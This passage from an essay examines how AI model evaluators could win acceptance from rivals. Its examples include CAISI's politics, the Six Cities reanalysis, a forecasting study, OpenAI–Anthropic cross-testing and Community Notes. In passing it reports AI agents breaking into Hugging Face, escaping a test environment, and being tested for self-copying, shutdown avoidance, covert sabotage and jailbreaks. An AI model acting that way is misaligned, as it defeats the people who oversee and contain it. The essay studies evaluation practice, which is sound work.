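Christiano kept his post when the presidency changed hands, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still described him as head of AI safety in July 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026 after he had led CAISI for four days. According to Transformer, it did so partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. If so, a director's former employer mattered more than his ability, and Anthropic would have good reason to wonder whether CAISI could treat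 it fairly.

In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes a dispute inside the government over testing. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, wanted security officials to have more say, while some colleagues thought the work already belonged to CAISI. David Sacks worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow companies down. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power, which suggests that it accepted the agency to some degree. It might also have preferred a small civilian agency because companies could expect the National Security Agency to delay their releases.

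Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish (Budd, 2026). He wrote that the country's top AI developers trusted its experts, and he valued its reports for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The letter shows that CAISI has some conservative support, but praising an agency for exposing a rival's weaknesses will not persuade the rival that it is neutral.

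The order to stop can't have been absolute at first, because the reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in July. CAISI tests American models as well, but Transformer found that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. A Chinese developer who looks at the public record therefore sees a one-sided selection, even if every number is right, because CAISI publishes whole reports about Chinese models and uses American ones mainly for comparison.

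By November CAISI had stopped publishing and had no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said that its leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the agency more attention and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Both could happen, leaving the agency better funded but less independent.

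### Dropping "safety" from the names

The British government was the first to rename its institute, changing it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government added that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, so researchers on discrimination could no longer look to it for work on bias.

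The American institute became CAISI in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes Lutnick complaining that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The agency was now supposed to strengthen American competitiveness, examine foreign models for hidden dangers, and guard against excessive regulation by foreign governments. Those instructions openly put it on one side of a commercial contest, which gives Chinese developers a much bigger problem with the agency than its name.

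In December 2025 the international network of such institutes dropped the word too, renaming itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members said the new name described their technical work. By October 2026 the American agency had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that researchers use the term for machines that surpass people at everything, and that today's models do not.

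Evidence that the new names changed who trusted these bodies is hard to find. No one seems to have surveyed the same developers before and after. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the American institute under President Biden and kept working with it under its new name, and much of the testing stayed the same. Republicans such as Budd may have found CAISI easier to defend than a "safety" institute, but their support seems better explained by the agency's reports on Chinese models, which it had started publishing by then and which Budd praised.

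### Bodies above the rivals

The international network of AI safety institutes comes closest to shared testing. It began in 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its joint exercises let institutes compare methods on the same models, though some members have had much more control over the testing than others. China isn't a member, and the network grew out of a summit agreement among the United States and its partners, so its results can settle disputes among those partners but initially have little authority with the Chinese government.

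The International AI Safety Report has attracted more countries by requiring less cooperation from them. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts write it, and its advisory panel includes people nominated by about 30 governments, including China's. It reviews published research and doesn't test anything, so no government has to hand over a model. The United States took part in the first edition, in January 2025, but declined to back the second, in February 2026, and gave no public reason. It may have disliked the contents, or the decision may reflect the administration's general retreat from international bodies.

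The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members, who include Americans and Chinese, serve as individuals, and no more than two come from any one country. When the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. She objected to the UN having such a role at all, so changing the membership would not have satisfied her. The panel summarises evidence instead of testing models, so an American company could ignore its conclusions without having to dispute a result about its own product.

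In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. It includes only the two governments with the most at stake, leaving out the British institute and countries that mostly use models developed elsewhere. The dialogue could help the two governments warn each other about an accident. To settle a dispute like the one over DeepSeek V4, they would also have to agree on which tasks to use and who runs them. It would be easiest to start with open-weight models, because neither side would have to ask for access.

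## Arrangements that have brought opponents to accept a result

The United States and China would have to agree on who runs a joint test of an AI model before they could accept the test. American regulators and vehicle makers already shared a referee when a dispute about air pollution began in 1997, and that referee kept an unusually full record of its work.

### A referee that both sides paid

In 1993 the Harvard Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years, reported a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Two years later, a study of about 552,000 people enrolled by the American Cancer Society found a difference of 17 per cent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on both in 1997 to justify a new limit on fine particles. Industry and members of Congress wanted the data, but the researchers had promised to keep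 participants' details confidential.

Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to recheck the work. It received half of its money from the EPA and half from 28 companies in the motor industry. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the procedure:

1. The institute's board appointed nine experts to oversee the project. It excluded anyone who had worked on the studies. It did not automatically exclude people who had spoken publicly about the new limit, but considered what they had said and in what tone.
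2. Advisers from industry, government, universities and other organisations commented on the plans. The original researchers and their critics attended a workshop on what to check.
3. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The experts chose one from Canadian universities, led by Daniel Krewski, after considering each team's ties to Harvard and any research meant to support one side.
4. Everyone signed an agreement on the data. Krewski's team got full access on secure computers and had to return or dispose of the data afterwards.
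5. The team presented its plan for public comment. Auditors then checked a sample of the original records, and the team repeated the original calculations before trying other methods.
6. A separate panel reviewed the results. The original researchers could publish a reply but took no part in the reanalysis.

Krewski's team got 28 per cent instead of 26 for the six cities, and 18 instead of 17 for the larger study. Most of the other methods changed the results little, but a few produced findings that critics could use. In the six cities, the link between particles and deaths became much weaker once the team allowed for the fall in pollution over the years. In the larger study, it weakened when the team included sulphur dioxide. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

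Harvard and the Cancer Society showed that they accepted the institute as referee by handing over the data before they knew the result. The vehicle makers also showed acceptance by continuing to fund the institute after a result that mostly favoured the regulator. Other industries were less committed. Power companies and hauliers weren't among the institute's regular funders, and industry groups fought the limit in court until a federal appeals court upheld it in 2002.

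Later critics mostly argued about what the figures meant. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, 2012) describes objections from 2005 and 2007 that the statistical models did not properly control for other differences between people and that the studies had few observations at low pollution levels. *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality* (Arnett, 2010), published by a think tank that campaigns against regulation, repeats the original 26 and 17 per cent figures and calls the association weak.

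The demand for the raw data also returned. In August 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives voted to subpoena it from the EPA. The House later passed several bills to stop the agency from relying on studies whose data were not public, but the Senate never passed them. The EPA adopted a milder rule in January 2021, and a federal judge struck it down within a month. These critics wanted to examine the data themselves, and an earlier examination by a team somebody else had chosen did not satisfy them. An evaluator that reads an AI company's confidential records can expect the same complaint.

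The reanalysis also took more than three years from Harvard's request to the final report. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI had released a much stronger model by September.

### Opponents who designed a study together

The dispute over whether AI could destroy humanity has no published number that a new team could recalculate, as the Six Cities dispute did. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and agree in advance what would count as evidence for each side. They ran it in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024.

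The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with very good records at predicting events) and two specialists. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy also paid for the study.

Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Their main job was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would most change each group's forecast of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030.

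| Median forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused even these small changes. Both groups could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. They also agreed on more than the table suggests. Each group thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

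The most useful result for evaluators concerns one of the strongest cruxes, which was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics had little faith in theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect their views. The concerned group said it would worry less if years went by without one. So two groups that agreed on very little had chosen the same kind of evidence, and were willing to accept it from the same sort of evaluator, before anybody knew what it would show.

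Still, the participants expected that resolving one of the best cruxes would, on average, close the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or about 5 per cent. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Dan Kahan might see this as group loyalty, though it is also reasonable to learn from well-informed colleagues.

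The sceptics were mostly forecasters with no product to defend, so the experiment may be a poor guide to how an open-weight developer would behave. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is a journal version of the same study. There seems to have been no second round, though METR's August 2026 report on the agents that broke into Hugging Face would be a good reason to hold one. The 22 participants could say whether an escape from a test environment counts as the demonstration they had in mind.

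### Competitors testing each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, after the other company had switched off some of the filters that would have interfered. They exchanged results to avoid misunderstandings before both published on 27 August.

Each company reported some results that favoured its competitor. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) judged that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. They were more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. But the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3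 and o4-mini, and they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test for invented facts.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons, with good reason. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6 per cent of transcripts. The software may also have made OpenAI's models look safer in a test of covert sabotage. Claude models succeeded more often, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the software discarding the models' private reasoning between turns. (OpenAI complained about the same fault in ARC-AGI-3 a year later.) One of OpenAI's tests used prompts that people had developed by attacking OpenAI's own models, so it could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

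Anthropic had Claude score many of the transcripts and hid the name of the model being scored, except where the model had named itself. Claude might still have recognised its own style. The two companies also had a reason to be polite, since each held potentially embarrassing results about the other.

OpenAI accepted the findings in the sense that it didn't dispute them. It wrote that they generally matched problems it was already working on, and it pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had released before the reports came out. So it isn't clear that Anthropic's tests changed anything OpenAI did. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude shortly afterwards, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, even though both teams wanted more joint testing.

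No second exchange seems to have followed. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to a formal agreement under which each would have tested the other's commercial models without keeping the data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story, adds that the deal excluded unreleased models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as continuing, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeated a second-hand report that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

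Elon Musk proposed that the main American AI companies and three or four Chinese ones test one another's models before release, but said that his competitors had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Under the plan, a competitor could publicise any problem the developer left unfixed, and the government would step in only if a company ignored serious warnings, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"* (2026). Musk admitted that nobody could force China to take part.

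Companies have several reasons to refuse. A tester learns where a competitor's model breaks, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. Ehsan also points out that if a company releases a model after a competitor's written warning, anyone who later sues the company can use that warning as evidence. This risk became easier to imagine when California sued OpenAI. ITPro reported that the suit cited 80 incidents and concerned what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". Smaller developers may worry that two large companies will certify each other and make the tests too expensive for everyone else.

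### Approval from people who usually disagree

Mutual testing involves a handful of companies. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for agreement among very large numbers of users. Anyone in the programme can write a note to correct a misleading post, and others rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't simply display the notes with the highest average. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues at the company described its basic model in 2022:

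predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept is high for someone who likes most notes and low for a harsh critic. The rater and the note each have a factor that describes viewpoint. If the two factors have the same sign, the model predicts a better rating, and if the signs differ, a worse one. The algorithm works out the factors from which raters tend to agree with each other, so nobody labels users as left-wing or right-wing. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model accounts for viewpoint and the rater's generosity. In the original version, X showed a note when its intercept reached about 0.40.

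Suppose, for example, the overall mean is 0.5, every rater's intercept is 0, and the raters belong to two camps with factors of +1 and −1.

| | Rating from the +1 camp | Rating from the −1 camp | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that one camp likes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note that both camps like | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the first note, the model predicts a rating of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from one camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from the other. Viewpoint fully explains the ratings, so the note gets no credit for general approval, even if 90 of 100 raters belong to the +1 camp and the average rating is 0.9. For the second note, viewpoint explains nothing, so the intercept has to account for the approval. The real algorithm also penalises large values when it fits the model, and penalises intercepts more heavily than factors, so it credits a note with general approval only when viewpoint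 explains the ratings poorly.

In a 2024 experiment with 1,810 Americans, Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found that people on both sides of politics trusted community notes more than a simple warning label. Most of the extra trust came from the explanation in the note, and less came from ordinary users having written it. An AI evaluator might get much of the same benefit by explaining its findings clearly.

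Agreement also takes time, and sometimes is never reached. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that reposts of a misleading post fell by about 46 per cent once a note appeared. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because most reposts came before the note. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which users had written accurate notes. X had not shown the notes to all users on 74 per cent of those posts.

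No AI evaluator seems to have used this method on its reports. It would probably work best if people rated each claim separately. Open-weight developers and safety campaigners might both approve of "the scoring code rejects correct answers to 12 tasks" while disagreeing about "this model is too dangerous to release". But few people are qualified to rate such claims, and a company could tell its staff how to vote. A single factor also can't describe a dispute that divides open developers from closed ones and Americans from Chinese at the same time. An alarming finding may be true even if one camp never approves of it, so an evaluator shouldn't use the ratings to decide what to publish.

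### Fair procedure and mixed panels

An evaluator can't always wait for rivals to agree, but research on procedural justice offers some hope that people will accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in the 1970s that people care about having a chance to present their case. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with 179 students who were about to receive a work target. Students who gave their opinion before the experimenters set the target thought the procedure fairest. Those who could speak only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still thought it fairer than did those who had no say.

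The second result is slightly worrying, because an evaluator could apparently make a procedure look fairer by holding a consultation it meant to ignore. Procedure may also have only a limited effect on acceptance. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues concluded in 2019, from a large number of experiments, that people's acceptance of a political decision depends far more on whether they like it than on how it was made.

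Who makes the decision also has some effect. In 2025 Cameron Martel and colleagues published an experiment in which 3,000 Americans judged hypothetical panels that would decide whether online posts were harmfully misleading. Respondents rated expert panels as more legitimate than ordinary lay panels. But a lay panel gained legitimacy if it was politically balanced, large or knowledgeable, or if its members discussed their decisions. Lay panels with the best combination of these features were rated about as legitimate as expert panels. Republicans rated expert panels lower than Democrats did, but still preferred them to ordinary lay panels.

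These participants didn't have to live with a panel's verdict. In a smaller experiment from 2022, Christina Pan and colleagues showed 100 American Facebook users specific moderation decisions. Participants again saw expert panels as the most legitimate, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more. A balanced panel may therefore help an AI evaluator with people who are undecided or who lose only a little from the result, but it would be unwise to rely on one to win over a company whose product has just failed.

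### A sequence for an AI evaluator

An evaluator could combine the parts of these arrangements that worked. It should probably start with a fixed version of one model and a narrow question. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the result. Each source would give a disappointed developer something else to dispute.

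Before the test:

1. Ask each community to write down which result would change its mind, and by how much. *Tried in AI for forecasts about risk, but not, it seems, for a test of a particular model.*
2. Appoint a small panel from several communities to oversee the test, and have its members disclose their ties and step aside where necessary. *AI evaluators have tried disclosure; the mixed panel is inferred from the Six Cities reanalysis and the experiments on juries.*
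3. Have a common fund pay the evaluator, and assign the evaluator at random from a qualified list. *Inferred from the pollution audits in Gujarat.*
4. Publish the harness, the scoring rules and the date when the report is due, and invite objections while the rules can still change. *Tried in part: MLPerf lets competing chip makers agree on the rules first, and Transluce announced its work at OpenAI in advance.*

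During the test:

5. Let each developer confirm that its model is running properly before anyone sees a score. *Tried in part: CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of its published results.*
6. Hide the models' names from whoever scores the answers. *Tried by Anthropic in 2025.*
7. Have a second team repeat a random sample of the runs. *Inferred from Gujarat; the audit of the Six Cities records was similar.*

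After the test:

8. Show the developer a draft so that it can correct mistakes, but allow redactions only in categories fixed beforehand. *Tried in part: Anthropic's agreement with METR limits redactions in this way, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports.*
9. Publish the developer's reply and the panel's disagreements together with the report. *Inferred from the Six Cities reanalysis.*
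10. Ask people from every community to rate the report's main claims, and show which ones win approval across the camps. Publish the other claims too. *Inferred from Community Notes.*
11. Go back to what each community wrote in the first step and ask whether it has changed its mind. If it hasn't, ask it to explain why in public. *Inferred from adversarial collaboration; the forecasters' own questions mostly won't have answers until 2030.*
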